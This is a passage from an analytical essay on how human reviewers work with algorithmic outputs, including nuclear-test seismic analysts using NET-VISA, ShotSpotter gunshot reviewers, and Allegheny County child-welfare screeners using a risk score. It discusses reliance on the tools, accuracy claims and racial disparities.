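The true share of rejected events is higher, because the REB also contains events that were never in SEL3. Graham and Le Bras counted individual events from 2000 to 2020 and found that about 50% of SEL3 events did not reach the REB, while about 17% of REB events were additions. At those rates, the longer period would have 635,000 events kept from SEL3 (half of 1,270,000) and about 129,000 additions (17% of 760,000), for a total of about 764,000, close to the actual 760,000. For the LEB, subtraction gives a rejection rate of 26%, while counting events individually gives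 about 43%.

Even the 50% is not a rate of false alarms. The difference between 43% and 50% is events that analysts accepted as real but that did not meet the stricter criteria. Analysts also merge two candidates when the software has split one earthquake in two, and separate candidates that mix signals from two earthquakes. The share also varies between datasets. Experts rejected more than 58% of automatic events in the dataset that Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues used.

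Such a high error rate gives analysts good reason to stay alert. A seismic analyst who accepted every candidate would be wrong about a large share of them every day, whereas radiologists using accurate software may go a long time without seeing it miss a cancer.

### Searching for what the software missed

In *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, Ali and Alamneh describe three ways analysts find missed events. One tool displays when waves from a possible event should have reached each station, so analysts can look for signals at those times. Another suggests events found by a newer program, NET-VISA. Analysts also search the recordings by eye, especially after large earthquakes.

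Ali and Alamneh attribute about 17% of the final REB to all this searching. Most of the added events have magnitudes below 4.0 and fewer than eight arrivals that help locate them. A second look matters most for these events because a small or muffled nuclear test would also produce a weak signal.

The search also provides data that few institutions have about an algorithm's misses. Ali and Alamneh recommend using the missed events to find out whether GA fails at detecting signals, timing them or linking them. But an event that both the software and the analysts miss is not counted, so the software's miss rate is at least 17%.

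### How NET-VISA scores a candidate

NET-VISA came out of a project that CTBTO began in 2009 with academic specialists in machine learning. It uses the same detections as GA but looks for the set of events that best explains all of them, given what is known about earthquakes and each station. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) explains that NET-VISA's model includes the probabilities of false and missing detections, so a station that detects nothing also provides evidence.

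The program first treats detections as direct waves and proposes events that could have caused them. It then alternates between reassigning arrivals to events and improving each event's location, depth, time and magnitude. For the second step it tries 100 random variations and keeps the best. Each candidate gets a score:

score = P(the event happened and caused these arrivals) / P(no event happened and these arrivals are noise or echoes)

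"Echoes" here means the vibrations that follow an earlier wave. If the score is below 1, noise is the better explanation and the program discards the candidate.

As an invented example, suppose that three stations each have a detection that is 20 times as likely under a real event as under noise. Together they multiply the odds of an event by 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000. A fourth station would have detected such an event 90% of the time but detected nothing, which multiplies the odds by about 0.1. If the odds of an event at that place and time started at 1 to 400, the score is 8,000 × 0.1 / 400 = 2, and the model keeps the candidate. If a fifth, equally sensitive station also detected nothing, the score falls to 0.2 and the model drops it. The real model also uses wave strength, direction and slowness.

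The starting odds depend partly on where earthquakes have happened before. This could be a serious flaw in a system meant to detect bombs, which may explode where earthquakes don't occur. The developers therefore gave every location some probability of an event. They also checked how location affected the score for North Korea's test of February 2013. The total, a sum of logarithms, was 821.5, and location contributed only −12.7. That is reassuring for a magnitude 4.9 explosion that many stations recorded, but less so for a weak one. Across the events of 2013, the location part ranged from −4.4 to −23.8, a difference that could decide whether a candidate event with little other evidence is accepted.

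The score resembles a confidence score but can't be treated as a calibrated one. If the scores are natural logarithms, 821.5 implies odds of more than 10^350 to 1, which no record of past events could confirm. Even the lowest-scoring surviving candidates are supposed to be more likely real than not, but analysts accepted only 36% of the extra candidates in an early trial. Those were hard cases that GA and earlier searches had not produced, so the score may be more accurate on ordinary ones.

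Analysts probably don't work from the score. The developers write that the program stores its final scores in database tables, but neither they nor the Centre staff who have described the review procedure, including Ali and Alamneh, mention showing the scores to analysts. In the staff accounts, analysts press a "NET-VISA button" and get candidate events, which they examine like any others. An analyst may be able to look up a score, but the procedure doesn't depend on it. Analysts can therefore over-rely or under-rely on the candidate event, with its proposed location and arrivals, rather than on its score.

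Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues suggest a more informative alternative, which compares each candidate with a physical model of a real event of the same size at the same place and calculates a few separate scores. These measure, for instance, how well the pattern of silent stations and the recorded signals each fit the model. A simple classifier combines the scores, and an analyst can see which part of the evidence looks wrong. They propose the method to screen out false events before review and have not tested whether it changes analysts' decisions.

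### Why it began as a source of extra candidates

By 2017, NET-VISA had done well in tests. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* reports that it missed 60% fewer events than GA. In a trial on 2013 data, NET-VISA's list included more of the events with independently known locations than either SEL3 or the analysts' own list, but it was also the longest of the three.

Replacing GA was still risky because several teams depended on its output every day and it had detected every North Korean test since 2006. NET-VISA's main advantage was that it found events GA missed, and the Centre could get that benefit while keeping GA. Analysts would review SEL3 as before, then see only the NET-VISA events they had not already dealt with.

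Two analysts tried this on eight days of data. For three days that the Centre had already fully analysed, NET-VISA produced 116 new candidates. The analysts accepted 42 for the LEB, of which 6 met the REB criteria. For the other five days, they first removed the events that earlier scanning had added. NET-VISA then produced 177 candidates, of which they accepted 75, including 33 for the REB. The program began running alongside GA in July 2017, and all analysts started using its candidates in January 2018.

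The acceptance rates of 36% and 42% are evidence against automatic acceptance, since analysts rejected most of the candidates. The rates can't establish whether analysts rejected the right ones, because no one had an independent record of which of those small events were real.

### What happened after January 2018

Qorbani, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive analysis prospective on implementation of the NET-VISA*, compared two 1,200-day periods before the introduction of NET-VISA with one after it. The number of LEB events rose by 4.6%, or about seven a day, and the number found by scanning rose by 17.9%. They attribute the increase to NET-VISA.

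That is plausible, but the earthquakes and the operating stations differed between periods. The extra period before the change gives some idea of how much the totals vary anyway, though one more period is limited evidence. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues add in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* that the number of SEL3 events fell slightly from 2018 to 2021, which they attribute to fewer earthquakes, while the number of LEB events did not fall. If they are right, NET-VISA contributed more than 4.6%. But the number of SEL3 events would also have fallen if GA had started to miss more events, and analysts would then have had more to find by any method.

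The short trials avoided this problem because they compared results with and without NET-VISA on the same days. The three-day trial gave 14 extra LEB events a day, twice the later increase. It involved only two analysts, who knew they were testing the program and may have searched more thoroughly than analysts do in routine work.

Both comparisons count a candidate event as a gain if an analyst accepted it. If an analyst accepted a convincing but false event from NET-VISA, the total would still rise, so over-reliance would look like improvement. Ruling out this possibility would require checking the additional events against denser local networks, which can often confirm small earthquakes that a sparse global network barely detects.

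Much of the gain was also in events too weak for the REB. Graham and Le Bras noticed that after January 2018 analysts added proportionately more events to the LEB than to the REB, but they wanted a longer record before drawing conclusions.

### Making NET-VISA the main list

Ali, Qorbani and colleagues recommended swapping the two programs, so that analysts would start from NET-VISA's list and spend less time scanning. *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) described tests of the program in a full operational configuration, with a human analyst reviewing its results. In 2025, Working Group B, the CTBTO body that deals with verification, approved the change, which is to make NET-VISA's list the starting point for analysts in provisional operations. CTBTO reports the approval but not a completed switch.

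Since 2018, NET-VISA had updated its estimates of station behaviour every week from the previous 60 days of the LEB. The approved version instead uses *long-term priors*. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes these as estimates from about five to ten years of data, kept for a year or more. They should make results more consistent, but may make the program slower to adapt when a station's performance changes. In both versions, the estimates come from events that analysts have accepted. Once those analysts start from NET-VISA's own list, any false events they accept could affect the events it proposes later.

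Qorbani, Wang and colleagues report that the number of analysts at the Centre has grown only slightly while the number of events has risen sharply. At least 20% of the work exceeds the unit's capacity, so it often brings in two outside helpers. Large earthquakes can make the overload far worse. After the magnitude 9.1 Sumatra earthquake of December 2004, SEL3 contained so many candidates that normal review became impossible, according to *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026).

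Whether the swap will help depends on which tasks take longest. From July 2018 to July 2019, SEL3 contained 69.75% of REB events, and 55.90% of SEL3 events were not in the REB. For NET-VISA's list, the figures were 86.36% and 52.54%. The table converts these percentages into event counts per 100 REB events, assuming that each REB event found by an automatic list matches one event on that list.

| For every 100 REB events | GA's list | NET-VISA's list |
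|---|---|---|
| **Candidates to review** | 158 | 182 |
| **Candidates in the REB** | 70 | 86 |
| **Candidates not in the REB** | 88 | 96 |
| **REB events not on the list** | 30 | 14 |

Starting from NET-VISA's list would thus give analysts about 7 more candidates that don't reach the REB, but about 17 fewer events to find in some other way. This would probably save time, since building an event from scattered signals should take longer than dismissing a bad one. The real saving will be smaller than the table suggests, because analysts already get NET-VISA's extra candidates after they finish SEL3. The figure of 30 is also well above the 17% that analysts add by searching, probably because the comparison counts events as matching only if they share arrivals, and analysts sometimes rebuild an event almost completely.

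The comparison is also biased towards GA, because analysts started from its list, and towards NET-VISA, because they then added events from it. The trial on 2013 data avoided the bias towards NET-VISA, since no analyst had seen its candidates that year, and NET-VISA still matched the REB better than GA did.

Replacing GA with NET-VISA will also change how useful the analysts' checks are. GA ignored silent stations, so a silent station gives analysts new evidence against a GA candidate. NET-VISA already takes silent stations into account, so an analyst who rejects one of its candidates because a station was silent may be counting that evidence twice, as the radiologists did with shadows on X-rays. Analysts will add more by checking what the model handles less well, such as deep events. NET-VISA did slightly worse on events deeper than 300 kilometres, although there were few of them.

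CTBTO is also rebuilding the rest of its seismic software. National data centres will start testing modernised components at a session scheduled for 14 and 15 October 2026, according to CTBTO's *Alpha Tester Group SHI Reengineering Kick-off*. After the switch to NET-VISA, the share of events that analysts add will depend as much on how long they search as on the software. If they search less because NET-VISA's list looks more complete, that share will fall even if the program misses just as many events.

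## Reviewers who check gunshot alerts

ShotSpotter uses microphones on utility poles and buildings to pick up loud, sudden sounds in American cities. Software labels each sound as gunfire or something else, and a reviewer then decides whether to alert the police. Reviewers have less than a minute because the police are waiting, whereas seismic analysts who monitor nuclear tests have days to decide whether an event was real. The reviewers work for the vendor, SoundThinking, which was itself named ShotSpotter until 2023.

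*ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech* (Associated Press, January 2023) is the fullest public account of the reviewers' work. ShotSpotter installed its first sensors in 1996. Local police and emergency dispatchers judged each sound until 2011, when the company added its own reviewers.

### From a bang to an alert

A typical installation has 15 to 20 microphones per square mile, and the software locates a sound by comparing when it reaches different microphones. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a bang that reaches one microphone a second before another came from a point about 340 metres closer to the first. Max (2023), in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, warns that sound in a city bounces off buildings and takes irregular paths, which makes the location estimate less certain. Max heads the forensic science division of the public defender's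 office in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and opposes using ShotSpotter evidence in criminal trials.

According to the New York City Police Department's policy for the system (NYPD, 2026), at least three sensors must detect a sound before it goes to a reviewer. The recording includes one second before the sound and one second after it. The police get an alert, with the location and the number of shots, only if the reviewer decides that the sound was gunfire.

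A confidential 19-page operations document from 2021, obtained by the Associated Press (AP), contains the reviewers' instructions. Reviewers consider whether the sound has the cadence of gunfire, whether the waveform looks like "a sideways Christmas tree", and whether there is "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind". They can override the algorithm in either direction, and sufficiently compelling audio may outweigh every other characteristic. These criteria depend much more on the listener's impression of a recording than seismic analysts' criteria do, which are based on station counts that another analyst can check.

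Requiring literal certainty before sending an alert would make sense only if missing a shooting did no harm, and police buy the system because they think it does. In practice the phrase probably means that reviewers should feel no doubt, but they can feel certain and still be wrong. Robert Maher, a gunshot acoustics expert who read the document for the AP, said that some recordings are just a series of pings and "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot".

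A passage titled "Adopting a New York State of Mind" also discourages reviewers from expressing doubt. New York's police had asked the company to avoid alerts for "probable gunfire" and to send only definite classifications. According to the document, this trains reviewers to be decisive and is meant to prevent doubtful alerts. Experts who spoke to the AP feared that reviewers short of time would instead call doubtful sounds gunfire. Either could happen, since a reviewer who is 70% sure has to label the sound as gunfire or not. Either way, the police can no longer tell a doubtful alert from a clear one.

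Other cities kept the distinction, including Fayetteville, North Carolina, where police received some alerts marked "probable gunfire". In *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, Gettleman and Kendall (2025) report that these alerts, and alerts for only a few shots, were associated with finding less evidence and fewer victims. The label therefore seems to carry some information, though a single real shot also leaves less to find than a long burst.

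### The score that reviewers no longer see

Under the 2021 document, reviewers could consider whether the algorithm had "high confidence" that a sound was a gunshot. In June 2022 the company stopped showing them the algorithm's confidence rating. It told the AP it did so "to prioritize other elements that are more highly correlated to accurate human-trained assessment".

The company's statement mentions only the rating, so reviewers may still see the algorithm's label. The New York City Comptroller's June 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* says the review is meant to confirm or change the machine's classification, which suggests that they see it. If so, the label "gunfire" can still sway reviewers, who no longer have any indication of how far to trust it.

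The company's reason for hiding the rating is incomplete. Other clues may well predict the right answer better, but a weak clue is still useful if reviewers give it little weight. Hiding the rating helps only if reviewers gave it too much weight or if it distracted them during a task that lasts seconds. The AP's report includes no measurements of either effect.

There is still a good case for hiding the score. The reviewer and the algorithm analyse the same recording, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment failed to allow for this kind of overlap. The usual compromise, in which analysts judge first and then see the score, takes time that gunshot reviewers don't have. Independent judgments also matter for the software, because Ralph Clark, the company's chief executive, has said that human feedback improves its classifications.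 If reviewers rely on the algorithm's confidence, they will confirm some of its mistakes, and the software will receive those as correct answers.

Reviewers who see the algorithm's score can use it to settle doubtful sounds, which is an argument against hiding it. Suppose a reviewer thinks a faint pop is 60% likely to be gunfire, which is odds of 3 to 2. Suppose also that, among pops that sound this ambiguous, the algorithm gives a very low score to 5% of the real shots and 50% of the harmless noises. A very low score would then divide the odds by ten and reduce the probability to about 13%. A reviewer who can't see the score might send police to what is probably a false alarm.

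An institution could hide the score from the first reviewer and call in a second whenever the first disagrees with a classification that has a very high confidence score. The first judgement would stay independent, and only the conflicting cases would take longer. To test whether hiding the score helps, the company could have reviewers judge recordings of known origin with and without the score, much as Agarwal and colleagues did with X-rays.

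### What 90% agreement cannot show

In 2021 the company told the AP that its reviewers agreed with the machine's classification more than 90% of the time, and that it invested in them for the other 10%. This agreement rate doesn't show that either the reviewers or the machine are good at the job, since the invented analysts Ruth and Karl had the same agreement rate and very different accuracy. If the algorithm is right about 90% of sounds and reviewers overrule it on 10%, the final decisions could be anywhere from 80% to 100% right.

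Agreement is also likely by chance when one answer is much more common than the other, and reviewers dismiss most of the sounds that the sensors detect. If the algorithm and the reviewer each called 5% of sounds gunfire at random, they would still agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

The reviewers' opinions were also not independent of the algorithm's in 2021, because reviewers could still see its confidence. If agreement fell after June 2022, that would suggest the display had influenced them. The AP asked whether the 90% figure still held, but the company did not respond.

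Figures from Chicago look quite different. According to a letter to city council members that Max cites, reviewers rejected 648,332 of the 691,392 sounds (94%) that the algorithm classified as gunfire in eleven months of 2021. Both numbers could be true if the 90% figure includes harmless sounds that the algorithm and the reviewers both dismissed. But reviewers would have had to judge about 6.5 million sounds that year for the Chicago rejections alone to make up no more than 10% of all decisions. The AP describes the system as evaluating hundreds of thousands of sounds a year, so the two figures probably measure different things.

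Max argues that so much disagreement means either that the algorithm is highly inaccurate or that the reviewers spoil accurate results. The developers may instead have set the algorithm to pass on anything remotely like gunfire, so that it misses few shootings, and relied on people to sort the results. The 94% figure shows that Chicago's reviewers did not simply accept whatever the software called gunfire, but not whether they rejected the right sounds.

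### When police ask for another look

On the night of 1 April 2016, Joseph Ferrigno, a police officer in Rochester, New York, chased Silvon Simmons behind a house and shot him three times. Ferrigno said that he fired four shots after Simmons fired one at him. Simmons denied firing, according to the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. ShotSpotter's microphones in the city picked up several bursts of sound that night, but the system could not locate them, classified them as a helicopter and sent no alert.

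Police told the company about the shooting, and its analysts went back to the recording. The Democrat and Chronicle's *Is shot spotter reliable enough?* (2017) reports that they first counted three shots, then four, then five. Prosecutors said that the analysts found the fifth shot after being asked to review the audio again, and that the recording clearly contained five. Simmons's lawyers saw the changes as a sign that the company was too close to the police.

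Nobody disputed that Ferrigno had fired, so "helicopter" was almost certainly wrong. The police had information that the software lacked, and using it to correct the label was sound contextual validation. But Ferrigno said he had fired four shots himself, so only a fifth would support his claim that Simmons had fired too. If the analysts knew this, the request about the number of shots also told them what answer was expected.

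Context corrects an error when it adds evidence, such as a shell casing, a video or the time and place of a known shooting. But if the context is what somebody believes the analyst should find, the analyst may repeat that belief as the company's finding. A jury would then hear the police account twice, once from the officer and once from an apparently independent expert, which is the same double counting that misled radiologists. The company could reduce this risk by telling the analyst when and where to listen but withholding the expected number of shots until the analyst has recorded a count.

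The jury acquitted Simmons of attempted murder but convicted him of possessing a weapon. A judge overturned the conviction because ShotSpotter was not reliable enough to support it without other evidence (Democrat and Chronicle, *Judge tosses conviction of man accused of shooting at cop*, 2018). Simmons then lost his civil claims against the company in *Simmons v. Ferrigno, II et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York, 2023), but some of his other claims went ahead. In *Court to ShotSpotter Critics*, Clark and Dooher present a June 2025 appeals ruling in the same lawsuit as a vindication of the technology. The legal site CaseMine describes it as a non-precedential order about which evidence the court could admit. Neither ruling was about how often reviewers are right.

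In a similar dispute in Rensselaer County, New York, one company analyst heard four gunshots in a recording, while another heard three and a probable car backfire. The prosecution's theory was that there were three gunshots, and the analyst who heard three overruled the first and testified. In another dispute, in Chicago in 2018, the system recorded only two shots after federal agents fired at a man. Police asked for a manual check, and an analyst found five more, according to *Shots in the Dark*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI.

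The best-known case, that of Michael Williams, is different because the reviewer acted before police asked for anything. Chicago prosecutors charged Williams with murdering a man in his car in 2020, and he spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence. The algorithm had classified the sound as a firecracker with 98% confidence. A reviewer changed it to a gunshot within a minute of detection, according to SoundThinking's *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022). The news site Motherboard alleged that an analyst later moved the location as well, according to a Daily Beast article that notes a later update to Motherboard's story. SoundThinking replied that there had always been two data points, the coordinates of the shot and the nearest street address, and that nobody had changed either.

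The reviewer may well have been right to overrule a score of 98%, because somebody had shot a man. Even perfectly calibrated scores of 98% are wrong one time in fifty, which adds up to many errors in a system that records so many bangs. The prosecutors' use of the result is more open to objection than the reviewer's decision, because even a correct classification can't show who fired.

### What the accuracy figures measure

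SoundThinking says that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate. It commissioned a consultancy to check the claim, and the published audit, Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), confirmed it. Audits for city governments produced very different figures.

| Source | Client | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Edgeworth Economics** | SoundThinking | Errors that police reported to the company | 97.63% accuracy and 0.36% false alarms in 2022 |
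| **Chicago's inspector general, cited by Max** | City | Alerts after which police found evidence of a gun crime | 11% of alerts in 2020 and part of 2021 |
| **New York City Comptroller** | City | Alerts that police confirmed as shootings | 8% to 13% in the first half of 2023 |

The company's audit treats an alert as correct unless a client reports a problem and the company then accepts that it made an error. An officer who finds nothing usually can't tell whether the alert was false or the gunman drove away, so has no definite error to report. In 2020 the company received only 27 requests from Chicago to reclassify a sound, according to a subpoena response that Max cites. Edgeworth Economics tested whether clients that report few problems distort the result, and found that they changed it by less than one percentage point. But the test compares clients with one another, so it can't detect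 under-reporting that they all share.

The city audits have the opposite weakness, because real gunfire often leaves no trace that police can find. In a letter to New York's comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) pointed out that revolvers don't eject casings, casings can stay in a car, and witnesses may refuse to talk. The company also attached recordings of incidents that police had never confirmed but that it says anyone would recognise as gunfire. This objection is fair, but it doesn't support the 97% figure. The company also wrote that its New York contract requires 90% accuracy and that it has met this requirement "a majority of the time", which implies that it sometimes fell short.

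Estimating the share of real alerts from Chicago's 11% requires knowing how often police find evidence after a real shooting. If they find it half the time, about 22% of alerts were real. If they find it one time in five, 55% were real. For nearly all the alerts to be real, as the company's false-alarm figure implies, police would have to find evidence after only about one real shooting in nine.

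Police in Fayetteville could not confirm most alerts. In an evaluation commissioned by the city, Gettleman and Kendall could not use the data to distinguish false alarms from gunfire that left no evidence. Police found evidence, victims and suspects most often when a resident had also called 911. This may be because alerts without a call are more often false, or because residents are more likely to call about the shootings that leave the most evidence.

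Controlled tests would give better evidence, because testers know what made each sound. The company has run a test with real guns, but Max points out that it did not measure false alarms and took place in open areas on a quiet night, with an unusually dense set of microphones. In Virginia, testers of a rival system called SECURES also set off firecrackers to see whether they would trigger false alarms.

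Both the software and the reviewers need testing. Max wants large studies of the reviewers' error rates, like one in which 169 fingerprint examiners compared prints of known origin. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, helped run a 2022 study in which every listener identified voices less accurately than a voice-recognition system working alone. Identifying gunshots is a different task, so that study doesn't show whether ShotSpotter's reviewers improve on its algorithm. Morrison told the AP that he didn't know whether they do and that the company should find out.

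Reviewers are unlikely to learn from everyday work how accurate they are. When they dismiss a sound, no alert sends an officer to check it, and when they publish an alert, the officer who responds usually doesn't find out whether the sound was gunfire. Reviewers therefore lack the prompt feedback that taught Li and Steyvers's participants how much to trust a score.

Cities have continued to buy the system without such tests. SoundThinking (2026) reports 200,876 published alerts for 2025, down from 270,367 in 2022, and promises to keep human judgement in the loop on critical decisions. In a separate announcement of contract renewals, SoundThinking (2026) lists a five-year deal with Albuquerque and an extension in Fayetteville through 2029. Bianchi and Lennon (2026) report that New Bedford, Massachusetts, let its contract expire, but that the sensors were still active in August 2026 while the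 city negotiated a new one.

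## Child-welfare screeners and a score that was sometimes wrong

ShotSpotter's reviewers no longer see the algorithm's confidence, so nobody can observe what they do when it is misleading. Researchers were able to observe this among screeners who take reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. For more than a year, a computer fault made some of the risk scores on their screens wrong.

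The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse. For other concerns, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, the county can either send an investigator ("screen in") or close the report ("screen out"). The county uses the tool only for these other reports, which make up about four in five of the total.

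### From the phone call to the decision

A screener hears the caller's account, looks up the family in the county's records and runs the tool, which draws on earlier child-welfare reports and on records from courts, jails and other county services. The tool gives each child in the household a risk score from 1 to 20, but the screen displays only the highest score.

The original version combined two predictions: the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county closed the report, and the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The current version estimates only the chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

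Each number was meant to cover about a twentieth of the children in the data used to build the tool, so the scores are ranks, like those in the Swedish breast-screening trial. But high scores are common because the screen shows the highest of several scores. The original display labelled scores of 15 to 20 "high risk". Those six numbers should cover 30% of children, but Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues' *Extended Analysis* (2022) of the county's data found that 58% of children had that label. If a family has two children with unrelated scores, the chance that at least one is in the top 30% is 51%.

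The scores discriminate moderately well. Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025) cites an internal county figure of 0.72 for the AUROC.

In the original version of the tool, a foster-care score of 18 or more made the report a "mandatory screen-in", although a supervisor could close it after documenting the reasons. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a newer display. If the score is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, the screen hides the number and shows "High Risk Protocol". Investigation is then the default, and closing the report requires a supervisor's explicit approval. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, the screen shows "Low Risk Protocol", also without the number, and a recommendation to close the report. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and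 gets no recommendation.

A supervisor makes the final decision on every report and sees both the score and the screener's recommendation. Accounts differ on whether screeners make that recommendation before they see the score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes screeners who make a recommendation and then run the tool, while *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes screeners who use the score to reach their recommendation.

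### A fault that worked like an experiment

The fault made some database queries wrongly return zero. A family with four earlier reports, for instance, could enter the calculation with none. Screeners therefore saw some false scores, which researchers could not ethically have shown them on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners saw with scores recomputed from the correct records. Most were the same or close, but some were far apart. The comparison covers 11,802 reports, up to December 2017, on which screeners saw a score and had a choice.

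Screeners and supervisors investigated 66% of the reports that the screen marked as mandatory. This agreement rate doesn't show whether they rejected the right reports. The fault allows a better test, comparing reports that had the same displayed score but different correct scores. If screeners simply follow the display, they will investigate these reports at the same rate, but if they also use the call and the records, they will investigate more of those with higher correct scores.

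| Displayed | Correct score | Investigated |
|---|---|---|
| **Score of 11–15** | Higher than displayed | Almost 60% |
| **Score of 11–15** | Same or lower | About 30% |
| **Mandatory screen-in** | All reports with this label | 66% |
| **Mandatory screen-in** | Too low for this label | 57% |

Screeners did not follow the displayed score blindly. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever number they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. The investigators' findings support these choices. Of the investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those with an understated score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest. Investigators do not see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

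Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as reports that correctly received the same score. Over-reliance would produce this pattern, although small errors might have made little difference anyway. Screeners also investigated 57% of the reports wrongly labelled mandatory. The correct scores for many of these reports were probably still fairly high, so not all of the investigations were mistakes.

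Screeners could also have produced this result while ignoring the score, because someone who never looked at it would still investigate more of the families with worse records. De-Arteaga and colleagues address this by comparing decisions before and after the tool arrived. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, but the rate among reports that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. This is good evidence that the tool changed decisions. It is harder to explain why the displayed number made so little difference within that group. Screeners may have read the records more carefully once they had the tool, or the families with badly understated scores may have been worse off in ways the score did not measure.

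The recomputed scores have a weakness too. Some differ from the displayed ones because the records changed later, for example when someone identified a different adult as the suspected perpetrator. An investigation could itself reveal such information and raise the recomputed score, which would make it look as if the screener had spotted an error. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the false zeros.

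The test also covers only one kind of error. Screeners could open the same records that the tool had misread, so they could see a family's history even when the score didn't reflect it. The test doesn't show that they could spot a bad prediction based on correct data. They had also learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Experience with the tool may not teach new screeners much, since screeners never learned what happened to the families, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues.

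### What screeners knew that the tool did not

The call gives screeners information that the tool lacks, much as clinical history did for radiologists. Screeners told Cheng and colleagues that the score does not properly account for the current allegation. They can in principle also see the data the tool uses, but may not have time to read it all. A screener who has read about several earlier reports and then treats a high score as separate evidence may count those reports twice.

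Cheng et al. and Kawakami et al. observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. The visits included 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool. The examples show how screeners reason but are too few to measure how often screeners are right.

In one case, a caller said that a mother was not giving her daughter prescribed mental-health medicine. The tool recommended closing the report, but the screener wanted to investigate because the allegation was serious and an earlier report contained the same allegation. In another case, the score was 20, partly because the family had a long record of using public services. The screener recommended closing the report because the child was already in custody and a home visit would achieve nothing. A third screener recommended investigating a family with a score of 11. The caller had alleged drug use and neglect,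 some of the four children were young, and the family also had dental problems and a recent report of truancy. The screener said that one or two of these concerns would not have been enough.

Context can also mislead screeners. One screener quoted by GroupLens (2022), a research group at the University of Minnesota, said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If old convictions helped predict removals in the past, a screener who always dismisses them is ignoring evidence, even though the screener may be right about a particular family.

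Kawakami and colleagues found that how much screeners relied on the tool also depended on what they believed it could do, on pressure from the organisation, and on the difference between what the tool predicts and what screeners are trying to decide.

### Predicting removal, deciding on a visit

The screener has to decide whether someone should investigate now, but the tool predicts whether a judge will later remove the child. Even a perfect prediction of removal would not be enough for that decision, because the value of a visit depends on what it can change.

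Suppose one child has a 40% chance of removal but is already in custody, while another has a 3% chance of removal but is missing essential medicine. The first child has the higher risk score, but the second would benefit more from a visit. A screener who goes against the ranking and chooses the second child is not under-relying on the score. Screeners also distinguish immediate safety from long-term risk; a dirty home, for example, may be a risk without putting a child in danger today.

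The county's descriptions of the score blur the difference between harm and removal. An older page on its website says the score predicts "future involvement in child welfare". The current page, which presents the tool as still in use, says it estimates the likelihood of "harm within two years". The county cares about harm, but the model was trained on removals. A child can suffer harm without being removed, and courts can order unnecessary removals.

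The county's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) include the question of whether the tool merely predicts the child-welfare system's own decisions. Grimon and Mills defend removal as a target because it implies a high risk of maltreatment. Keeping the score from investigators also helps, because a high score then can't directly persuade them to seek a removal. A high score can still contribute indirectly if it leads to an investigation, which gives officials more opportunity to find grounds for removal.

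It is hard to establish whether the screener or the tool was right. If a screener closes a report and nobody removes the child, the child may have been safe, or nobody may have looked for harm. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as accurate if a removal followed within two years or a new report within two months, and a decision to close as accurate if neither happened. They first found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for screeners using it. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton and colleagues got 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for screeners, and they no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

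### Who gets investigated

Many critics worry more about race than about average accuracy. Black people make up 13.5% of the county's population, but more than half of all reports involve a Black child. Cheng and colleagues compared screeners' actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report scored 15 or higher. The table uses the corrected data, and its last row shows the results of applying a stricter policy to the same data.

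| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screeners before the tool** | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| **Screeners with the tool** | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| **Tool alone, scores of 15 or more** | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| **Tool alone, mandatory label only** | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The original gaps were 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for screeners using it, so the correction did not change the main finding. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 15-or-more policy would lead to investigations of about 59% of these children, while screeners investigated about 47%. But under the stricter policy, which would lead to investigations of only 27%, the tool's gap is also wider than the screeners'.

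Screeners' discretion can narrow the racial gap even if their judgment is poor. A screener who followed the tool on 40% of reports and tossed a coin for the rest would reduce a gap of 17.9 points to about 7. The faulty-score study suggests that screeners' disagreements with the tool were better than coin tosses, but the racial figures alone can't establish this. A difference in investigation rates is also not necessarily unjustified, since some groups of children may face greater danger.

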